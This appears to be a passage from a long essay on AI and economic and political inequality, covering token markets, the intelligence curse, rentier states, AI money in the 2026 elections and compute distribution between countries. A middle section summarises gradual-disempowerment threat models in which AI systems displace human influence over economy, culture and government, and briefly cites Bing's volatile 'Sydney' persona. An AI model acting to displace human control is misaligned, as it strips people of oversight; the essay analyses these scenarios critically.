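In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end relationships in which some people dominate others. Her book *Private Government* (2017) describes American employers as unaccountable governments that can regulate their workers' speech and dress, and sometimes what they do outside work. Rondel (2016) draws on a similar view of equality to criticize Frankfurt, who assumes that egalitarians want everyone to have equal amounts of something. Rondel finds egalitarianism most convincing as a view of how people should relate to one another.

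Anderson doesn't oppose every large income. She thinks that once everyone has what they need to take part in society as an equal, the acceptable amount of inequality depends partly on how easily the rich can turn income into higher status. Her position therefore depends on the third premise, much as Frankfurt's does.

By her standard, the household that became ten times richer could still have a serious complaint. If its members live on wages, they can leave a bad employer and look for another, but if they live on an allowance that a company or a rich patron can withdraw, they may be comfortable and still have to please whoever pays. A secure legal right to the income would remove much of this dependence.

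Her objection applies less well to the sale of tokens. Customers don't have to obey the company that sells them AI, and they can usually switch to another. Cheap expertise might also help some employees leave a domineering boss and start their own business. The relationship would become more like the one she criticises if people needed a particular company's AI to do their jobs or claim benefits, and the company could cut them off as it pleased.

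### Four tests for a harmful market

Debra Satz, another philosopher, proposes four questions to ask about a market in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). She asks whether people in the market have weak agency, because they know too little or someone else decides for them, and whether some are so vulnerable that they must accept almost any terms. She also asks whether the market does extreme harm to individuals, and whether it harms society by undermining the conditions people need to treat one another as equals.

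Weaker AI agents already put the people they represent at a disadvantage. In Project Deal, someone else's software bargained for each participant, and people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice that they got worse prices. People buying agents could protect themselves better if sellers had to publish how their agents perform against stronger ones.

Extreme vulnerability is harder to find in the sale of tokens. Satz's examples include poor people who sell a kidney out of desperation, whereas a person who buys tokens gets help for a little money. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer becomes less vulnerable when a competent legal model costs a few cents to use. Buyers could be extremely vulnerable, however, if AI became as necessary as electricity and one supplier controlled it.

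Buying tokens rarely does extreme harm to the buyer, but Satz also counts harm to people outside the transaction, such as workers whom AI replaces. She means damage to basic interests, which would include wages falling below what people need to live on, but not a fall in labour's share of income while wages rise.

The test of harm to society fits the argument about entrenched inequality best, because citizens could hardly deal with one another as equals if a few people could buy much more political influence than everyone else. But Satz doesn't think every harmful market should be illegal, since a ban can take away a poor person's best option without making them less poor. She often prefers regulation or redistribution.

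### Goods that nobody made for sale

The economic historian Karl Polanyi defined commodities as things that people produce for sale. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that labour, land and money don't meet this definition. Labour is human activity, land is part of nature, and banks and governments create money as a means of payment. Polanyi called all three fictitious commodities and thought a society would destroy itself if it left them entirely to markets. A mill owner can store unsold cloth until the price recovers, but an unemployed weaver still has to eat. In his account, people protected themselves from these markets with measures such as factory laws and trade unions.

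AI services don't fit Polanyi's argument, because companies build models and data centres to sell what they produce, which makes the services commodities in his strict sense. His argument applies better to the human work that competes with them. If AI pushed wages down to the 10 cents an hour that Byrnes considers possible, workers couldn't store their labour and wait for wages to rise. But Polanyi would be criticising an economy in which people depend on selling their labour to survive, and that existed long before AI.

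Timcke's essay *The Enclosure of the Mind* (2026) is a current version of this kind of critique, although it draws on Marx and doesn't mention Polanyi. Its title refers to the enclosure of common land in England, when landowners fenced off fields and pastures that villagers had shared. Timcke points out that AI companies train models on books, software and public discussion created by a great many people, then sell access through systems they own. He thinks debates about bias and safety miss the more important question of who controls those systems and receives the income from them.

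The comparison with enclosure is imperfect. Villagers could no longer graze their animals on enclosed land, but anyone can still read a book after a company has used it to train a model. The author may lose income if readers ask the model instead, which is a reason to pay the author.

Timcke also doubts that cheap access will last. He notes that railways and digital platforms accepted losses while they attracted users, and later became essential services under private control. If AI companies followed the same path, poor customers could come to depend on a service that they later can't afford. He cites the leading firms' enormous losses as evidence, but Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so its prices may be sustainable. Open-weight models also give customers an alternative if a company raises its prices sharply, as long as developers keep releasing good ones.

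### Objections to the sale and objections to unequal incomes

Some objections to selling tokens are objections to unequal purchasing power. If everyone had the same income and companies kept selling tokens as they do now, the landlord could no longer outspend the tenant merely because he was richer. Nobody would depend on a wealthy patron, so Anderson's main worry would largely disappear, and few people would face the desperation that concerns Satz.

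Satz would still have reason to criticise the sale of agents whose quality customers can't judge, since being richer doesn't help people notice that their agent is bargaining badly. Better information could solve that problem without ending the sale. Walzer would still forbid buying a verdict, but would have no reason to forbid buying help with a legal argument. Polanyi would still object if people had to sell their labour to survive, but equal incomes that didn't depend on work would also meet his objection.

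Timcke's objection would apply even if everyone became richer, because a few companies could still decide who gets access to machine intelligence and on what terms. But he objects to private control, which selling machine intelligence doesn't require, since a public body could own the data centres and charge for tokens.

None of these writers gives a strong reason to ban the sale of machine intelligence altogether. If a government banned the sale but left incomes unchanged, the tenant would lose her cheap legal model, while the landlord could still hire a lawyer.

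## Political power when governments and firms no longer need workers

Taxes or shared ownership can limit inequality only if governments introduce and keep them. Several writers fear that governments would have much less reason to do so if AI replaced workers.

The argument starts from what rulers need from people. A government needs money, which it raises mostly by taxing work and spending, and it needs officials to run the country and soldiers and police who will obey orders. Because people can withhold all of these, rulers offer them schools, courts, pensions and votes in return for cooperation. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as its officials and soldiers could offer people much less.

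Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, and she later pays $150,000 more in tax than she would have without it. The government gains $50,000. If machines take over most of the work she trained for, and the schooling raises her taxes by only $20,000, the government loses $80,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the school, but one that had to win elections might keep it open because parents want it. Anyone who argues that governments will stop funding schools when they no longer need workers therefore also has to explain why voters couldn't protect the schools.

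### The intelligence curse

The best-known version of this argument is *The Intelligence Curse* by Drago and Laine (2025), who expect the change to begin inside large firms. In their example, a company in 2030 can buy an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. At first the company only stops hiring junior staff, because firing people is unpleasant and the system still has faults. Better systems then take over the work of the layer above, and managers use a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion for layoffs. Eventually, they expect, most firms will keep only their top executives, and a few will replace those too.

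Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. They accept that regulation, trade unions and cautious managers could slow it, and that the firm with no people is their most speculative stage. American figures for September 2026 show no collapse in hiring, at least in the national totals. A hiring freeze would be hard to resist politically, because people a firm never hired can't go on strike.

The intelligence curse is the loss of companies' and governments' incentive to invest in people once their revenue comes from AI. Technology companies have offered staff free meals and laundry because they needed scarce skills, and they would have no reason to offer these to people they didn't need. Governments would rely less on income tax and more on taxing companies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of government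 revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenue sources start to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

A chapter of The Intelligence Curse adds a military example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm many infantry, and after iron weapons came into use, power spread more widely and inequality fell. Drones that a few people can command might have the opposite effect.

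### What oil did to governments

The comparison with oil comes from research on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than others. Researchers call a country that depends mainly on income from these resources a rentier state.

Rentier states differ greatly in how their people fare. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money.

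Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend whatever they believe they need to stay in power. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when oil money began to arrive, and he built clinics and schools partly to win people over. Oil had freed him from taxing his subjects, but they could still rebel. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI tokens before governments lose the incentive to do so, lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty despite the oil. That is hard to reconcile with these figures. But neither country's people could vote their ruler out.

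The effect of oil on democracy is more disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and religion, and the pattern wasn't limited to the Middle East. He proposed that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and fund stronger security forces, and that it lets countries grow richer without the education and skilled work that help people organise.

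Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons between countries can mistake a long-standing difference for an effect of oil. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, and so have both a dictator and a dependence on oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no evidence that countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

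Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. They found that after this change, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the income. AI profits currently go to private companies, so they make a government less dependent on its citizens only to the extent that it taxes or owns those companies.

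Even the evidence for a resource curse mostly concerns dictatorships that survived rather than democracies that collapsed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. It now has a public investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person.

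Norway gives rich democracies some reason for hope. It was a democracy with working institutions when its oil income arrived, and it has managed that income. Other rich democracies would also have working institutions in place when income from machine intelligence arrived. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay most of its taxes and staff its army, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if the state no longer depended on its people for anything.

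### How AI differs from oil

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. A ruler with oil still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, but AI might do both jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving.

Other differences make AI less dangerous than oil. An oilfield stays valuable for decades with moderate upkeep, but an AI model loses its lead within months, so its owner has to keep spending to stay ahead. Competition from open-weight models could also leave less profit for a ruler to collect. The ruler could still tax land, energy or data centres, but a government that wanted to share the gains could tax them too.

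Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, who will buy the oil even if the local population is poor. AI companies sell to firms whose customers are often ordinary people, so the AI companies would lose business if those people had no money. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone for long, because companies and rich people could increasingly trade with one another. For example, someone who wants to colonise Mars could keep many factories busy without selling anything to the public.

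### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to society as a whole. Drago and Laine mainly fear that a few people would hold the power everyone else had lost, but Kulveit and colleagues think even those few might lose it to AI systems, without any AI plotting to take over.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying. Shops stock the coffee their customers like because those customers have money to spend, and most of them have money because they can work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

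If firms no longer needed workers, people would lose influence over the economy as wages shrank and they had less to spend. Firms that kept humans in charge of investment and purchasing would lose to faster rivals that left those decisions to AI. People might still live well on dividends or public payments while most production served purposes other than theirs. In a worse case, people could no longer afford necessities because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

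Culture, which here includes beliefs and customs as well as art, has always depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could persist despite the damage it did to people. The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Stories about Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now imitate it easily. Sydney is weak evidence that culture can spread without people, since it did little harm and spread because people found it entertaining.

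Governments would stop depending on people in three ways. AI companies would replace workers as a source of tax revenue. Automated weapons and surveillance would replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI might also draft and interpret laws until they became too complicated for citizens to follow. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them what the law was and what to do about it.

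Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government, in correcting a damaged economy, can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and then earn more under the favourable laws.

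### Whether people would let it happen

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would accept this quietly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse the decline. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, and rival groups may organise against them. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

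This criticism is fair, because the paper describes many pressures but little resistance to them. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that each institution people might use is under pressure too. That makes resistance difficult but not impossible, and resisting will be easiest while people's work is still valuable.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation through which AI agents could hold assets, argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* also expects voting to continue but disputes how much it would decide, so keeping the vote doesn't settle the matter. Under a more useful test from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending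 on AI or on state payments doesn't meet this test if voters can still change the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more convincing case for how people could lose influence than for the loss being irreversible.

### An Oxford economist's worst case

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a "tail risk", an outcome that may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. In this scenario, the American government tries to stay ahead of China by exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then financing and guarding them. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, these companies buy up or squeeze out firms in other industries until they own much of the world economy. They could then punish a disobedient company, or a whole country, by cutting off its AI.

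This part of the scenario depends on AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho finished the essay days after DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model R1, and he accepts that cheap AI would greatly reduce the companies' power. Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed models by only a short time, which is evidence against power becoming concentrated in this way.

Carvalho's next argument would apply even if anyone could run strong AI. A feudal lord depended on stewards, blacksmiths and peasants, and owed them protection in return. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food, build its houses and clean its rooms. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government has no transactions to tax. The family also has no selfish reason to care whether anyone else is healthy or educated.

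The family would still need chips and minerals from elsewhere for its robots, and it would want courts and police to protect its land. A government that still controlled the courts and police could tax the land or the robots instead of the sales. Carvalho's scenario therefore works only if the rich have already captured the government or can defend themselves without it.

Carvalho also expects people to become less capable as AI improves. A student who reads that AI outperforms 85 per cent of programmers in competitions may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, AI will outperform a larger share of the next generation even if it hasn't improved. Carvalho compares the possible result with the loss of skills and traditions in Indigenous societies under colonial rule. The comparison is strained because colonial governments seized land and removed children by force.

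### Why elites gave people the vote

Carvalho takes his history of democracy from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), which argues that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Elites could have offered money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the unrest had died down. The vote made the promise credible because the poor could use it to keep demanding redistribution.

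The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel drew on this account in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Democracy has been rare for most of history and spread widely only after industrialisation. He worries that automation could reverse the conditions that favoured it. Strikes would lose their force, and machines could put down revolts. People without wages would also want far more redistribution, so elites would have more to gain from ending democracy.

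Another invented example illustrates the bargain. Suppose an elite owns $100 billion. If it refuses to share power, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything in a revolution, an average loss of $30 billion. Democracy would cost it only $20 billion in taxes, so it agrees to share power. If AI policing cuts the chance of a successful revolution to 5 per cent, the average loss from refusing falls to $5 billion, and the elite keeps power to itself.

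But suppose AI also makes the elite ten times as rich. A 5 per cent chance of losing everything now means an expected loss of $50 billion, so paying the same $20 billion as before would be worthwhile. If voters instead demanded the same fifth of its wealth, now $200 billion, the elite would refuse. Such an elite might gladly pay to keep everyone comfortable but not let them decide how much it pays.

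Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality of wealth but are less sure that democracy would end. They argue that people's power may rest on what they can destroy as well as on what they produce. Unemployed people can still block roads, cut cables and set fire to data centres, and there is more to destroy in a richer economy. Similarly, people in Oman could threaten the state even though it didn't need their taxes. People would lose this power if AI made revolt hopeless. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems helped to suppress later protests.

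Today's citizens are also in a better position than nineteenth-century workers, because they already have the vote. Pensioners pay little income tax, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. As long as most judges, officials and soldiers are human, an elite would need their help to take the vote away or make it meaningless. Voters could use that period to secure a share of the income from AI. The danger is that they might wait until machines had replaced the people who enforce the law.

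### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors are already trying to influence elections, though governments and firms still need workers. In 2026 much of their money went through super PACs, American groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

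Leading the Future and Public First disagree about regulation. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future wants federal rules in place of state ones, and that Meta set up its own super PAC partly to oppose state regulation. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Both positions could serve their funders' commercial interests. Stricter rules may help a company that already spends heavily on safety by making its rivals do the same.

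They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies with revenue above $100 million to publish security protocols and report serious safety incidents, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost the Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent more.

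Voters can't always tell what such spending is for. Leading the Future (2025) said it backed candidates who favoured a consistent national framework for AI, but its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, praised him as a Trump conservative and didn't mention AI.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress in November, and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. The totals are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who then lost nearly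 every statewide race.

A national swing to the Democrats explains part of these defeats, but hostility to AI probably contributed. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and several winning candidates campaigned against data centres. This is the kind of resistance that Jedlička says is missing from gradual scenarios. But it came from people who mostly still work and pay taxes, so it doesn't test what would happen if they did neither.

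Money can also influence legislation without deciding an election. A state legislator who saw what Bores faced may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill. But Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

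## Inequality between countries

Inequality between countries could grow even if voters in rich democracies secured a share of the income from AI. Norwegians could decide how to use their oil money because the oil was in Norwegian waters. By contrast, if people in Bangladesh lost work to AI, the companies that gained would mostly be American or Chinese, and Bangladeshis have no vote in either country. Their government could tax what those companies sell in Bangladesh, but the owners, the data centres and most of the profits would be abroad.

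### How poor countries caught up

Over about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, according to Trammell and Patel. Much of this catching up happened in East Asia, while many African countries fell further behind. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries could grow faster because they had plenty of workers but used them poorly. A tailor who sews two shirts a day by hand might sew 20 with an imported machine, and her country only has to buy the machine and learn to use it, not invent it. In a rich country, where every tailor already has a machine, a second one adds almost nothing, so output grows mainly when someone invents something better.

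Full automation would remove the advantage that poor countries' plentiful labor gives them in attracting investment. A robot would sew as many shirts in Ohio as in Dhaka, so an investor would have no reason to send it where workers are plentiful. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. If one country had 250,000 dollars of capital per person and another had 5,000, the first would stay 50 times as rich.

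Poor countries could lose out even while the world still needs workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a country that owns nothing but labour. It makes simple goods such as clothing and sells them abroad to pay for everything else. World output is

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labour, and workers everywhere receive the share 1 − α. A new technology that lets capital do more of the work raises α. The table shows what happens if α rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

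| Capital per worker, in the model's units | Change in world output | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7% | −11% |
| 10 | +26% | +5% |

Workers lose when there is little capital, because output grows too little to make up for their smaller share of it. With a lot of capital, labour is so scarce that saving some of it raises output enough for workers to gain too. For a small rise in α from 0.4, they gain only if there are more than about 5.3 units of capital per worker. The poor country has no income besides its workers' earnings, so its national income changes by the percentage in the last column.

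As in Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers can recover from the loss once owners have accumulated enough capital, but the loss may be permanent if land or minerals are scarce.

Korinek and Stiglitz emphasise that a government can tax the winners to compensate the losers only if both live in its territory. No institution does this on any scale between countries, and governments mostly look after their own citizens. The fifth premise, that no equalising force undoes the result, is therefore easier to defend for poor countries than for poor people in rich countries.

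The paper doesn't present this outcome as certain. Some inventions make workers more useful, and poor countries could adapt AI for farming and services. It also lists China, which has moved well beyond cheap labour, among the likely winners. The paper dates from 2021, before chatbots became common, and its example of a vulnerable export is clothing. Language models have since proved much better at programming and answering customers' questions than machines are at sewing, so India and the Philippines, which export office work, may be affected before Bangladesh, which exports clothing.

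### Why natural resources would not replace labour

Some poor countries have oil or minerals that an automated economy would need. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states for the oil rather than the local workers. But income from natural resources is only about 5 per cent of world income. If the poorer half of humanity owned all natural resources and had no other income, the average person in the richer half would have 19 times as much income as the average person in the poorer half. Poor countries don't own all the resources in their territory either, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

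Trammell and Patel expect the share of income that goes to natural resources to rise eventually, if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but perhaps not for a long time. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI may help producers use fewer resources, which would hurt resource exporters just as labour-saving technology hurts countries that rely on making clothes. An oil exporter that buys its food abroad could keep its current problems and have much less money. Exporters of rare earth metals might do better.

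### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

Epoch AI's earlier count, *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent in May 2025. It covered large clusters of chips, so the difference doesn't show that China's share has fallen. The Chinese figures are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data, which cover only verified systems, as a lower bound. Smuggling makes counting harder. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of the country's total compute, according to Epoch AI's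 median estimate, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A country can have data centres on its territory without controlling them. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They examined nine large cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had 132 sites with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had chips suited to training models, and the other nine could only run them. Brazil was the only country in South America with a site, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

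Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies. The census leaves out small local providers, so some countries probably have more of their own compute than it shows. It also counts sites without accounting for their size. The United States had 26 of the 132 sites, or a fifth, but its share of the world's AI compute is far larger.

The location and ownership of compute do not determine who uses AI. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many systems are available remotely, and a programmer in Nairobi can send requests to a model in Virginia. Location and ownership are better indicators of who earns money from AI and who can switch it off.

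### Who uses AI

Anthropic's Economic Index report from September 2025 divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore's score was about 4.6, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. Countries with 1 per cent higher income per person had about 0.7 per cent more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person uses Claude about five times as much per person, so use is less unequal than income. The index covers one company's product, which isn't available in China and appeals to wealthier users even within the United States.

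Microsoft estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the rich countries, used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Six months earlier the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 per cent. Microsoft described this as a widening divide. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, while people in the North remained about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own software and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access. They are probably least reliable where most people go online with a phone.

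Counting users also gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a month and a programmer who runs agents all day, so it can miss a growing gap between countries in how much people use a technology. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that, over two centuries, earlier inventions reached poor countries after shorter and shorter delays, but rich countries pulled further ahead in how intensively they used them.

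### What a country depends on when it rents AI

A country that buys all its AI from abroad has to accept the prices foreign sellers set. A 20-dollar monthly subscription takes 12 per cent of a yearly income of 2,000 dollars but only 0.3 per cent of an income of 80,000. Sellers adjust prices to local incomes, as OpenAI did when it introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India in August 2025, but they decide whether to offer a cheaper version and what it includes.

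The country also depends on foreign law and on how suppliers interpret it. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, a large Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company, and staff lost access to their e-mail. Nayara had paid for its licences, and neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

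Nayara lost access to office software, and it could turn to an Indian e-mail provider. A company that had replaced its engineers or accountants with a foreign AI system might find it harder to keep working if its supplier cut it off. But Nayara got its services back quickly, and suppliers that cut off customers too readily will lose business to competitors.

Export rules can stop a country from building an alternative. American controls keep the best chips and much of the equipment for making them out of China. China has more money and engineers to work around such rules than almost any other country, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

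Many governments therefore want "sovereign" AI. The Brookings Institution (2026) concludes that almost no country can feasibly control every stage, from chips to models, and treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. American technology companies now sell products meant to help. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase local control over computing and data, but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it. For example, an American company that runs a data centre in Germany can keep German files in the country, but American courts may still be able to order the company to hand them over.

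### The case for faster spread

There is also a good argument that AI will help poor countries more than earlier technologies did. A railway or a power grid takes decades to build, while anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot today. Chatbots are most valuable where experts are scarce. A village without a doctor gains more from decent medical advice than a city with several hospitals does, and it benefits whether or not it can export anything.

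Open-weight models reduce dependence on foreign sellers. Many of the best are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by only months. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek's free chatbot two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Once a university in Ghana has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can raise its price or withdraw it. But the university still needs chips, and if it rents them from a foreign cloud company, it depends on that company instead.

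Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Low revenue may make them eager to win users abroad with free models, or may eventually make them stop giving the models away.

Access to AI may not raise incomes much by itself. The Kenyan entrepreneurs who received an AI adviser earned no more on average than those who didn't. Cheap expertise also can't restore exports as a way for poor countries to catch up if foreign customers no longer need their workers. It could make people in those countries healthier and better educated while their incomes fell further behind those in rich countries.

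### Could one country outgrow all the others?

If every country's capital grew at the same rate, the relative gaps between them would stay constant. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether those gaps could widen until one country, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules, produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

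His argument assumes that AI and robots can do all work, physical as well as mental. A country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output and so still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first they grow by about 2 and 1 per cent a year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and 2. The larger economy becomes infinite in year 50, so the formula can describe only a period before physical limits slow growth down. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

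Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach it alone if it leads in AI, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

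No country can make everything it needs, and leaving the global supply chain for chips would be very expensive. But if output doubled every year, or even every few weeks, a leading country could soon make up the loss. It could also use the threat of leaving to get better terms from its trading partners.

Davidson is most uncertain about whether other countries could copy the leading country's technology. Copying is easier than inventing, which is why Japan and China once grew faster than the United States. DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. To stop copying, a government would have to prevent its own companies from selling their best products abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. He thinks those most likely to try this are an American-led group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized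 power.

So far, ideas have spread much more easily than hardware. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models, even though Huawei's chip output is only a small fraction of Nvidia's. If growth comes to depend on how many chips and robots a country has, as Davidson's argument assumes, export controls could hold rivals back more than the short lag between models suggests.

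One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks Davidson overestimates how easily other countries could copy the leader's technology. If AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at today's pace. Human engineers abroad would take months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that engineers abroad would have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader, but he accepted that copying might be too slow if the leader kept its best systems at home.

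Davidson and the commenter also disagreed about who would profit from factories abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to direct much of its production in places like Germany, where the local government could tax it. Suppliers that are hard to replace, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, could also demand a large share of the gains. The commenter compared this arrangement to colonial factories and railways in Africa and India, which mostly enriched Europeans. Poor countries are in a weaker position than Germany because few of them have a company like ASML.

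A country's lead might not last once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests that the lead could become permanent if the country claimed resources in space before then, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But other countries would foresee this and might try to stop it.

Even an overwhelming economic lead would not necessarily let a country dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead might eventually find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. Most poor countries have no nuclear weapons to protect them.

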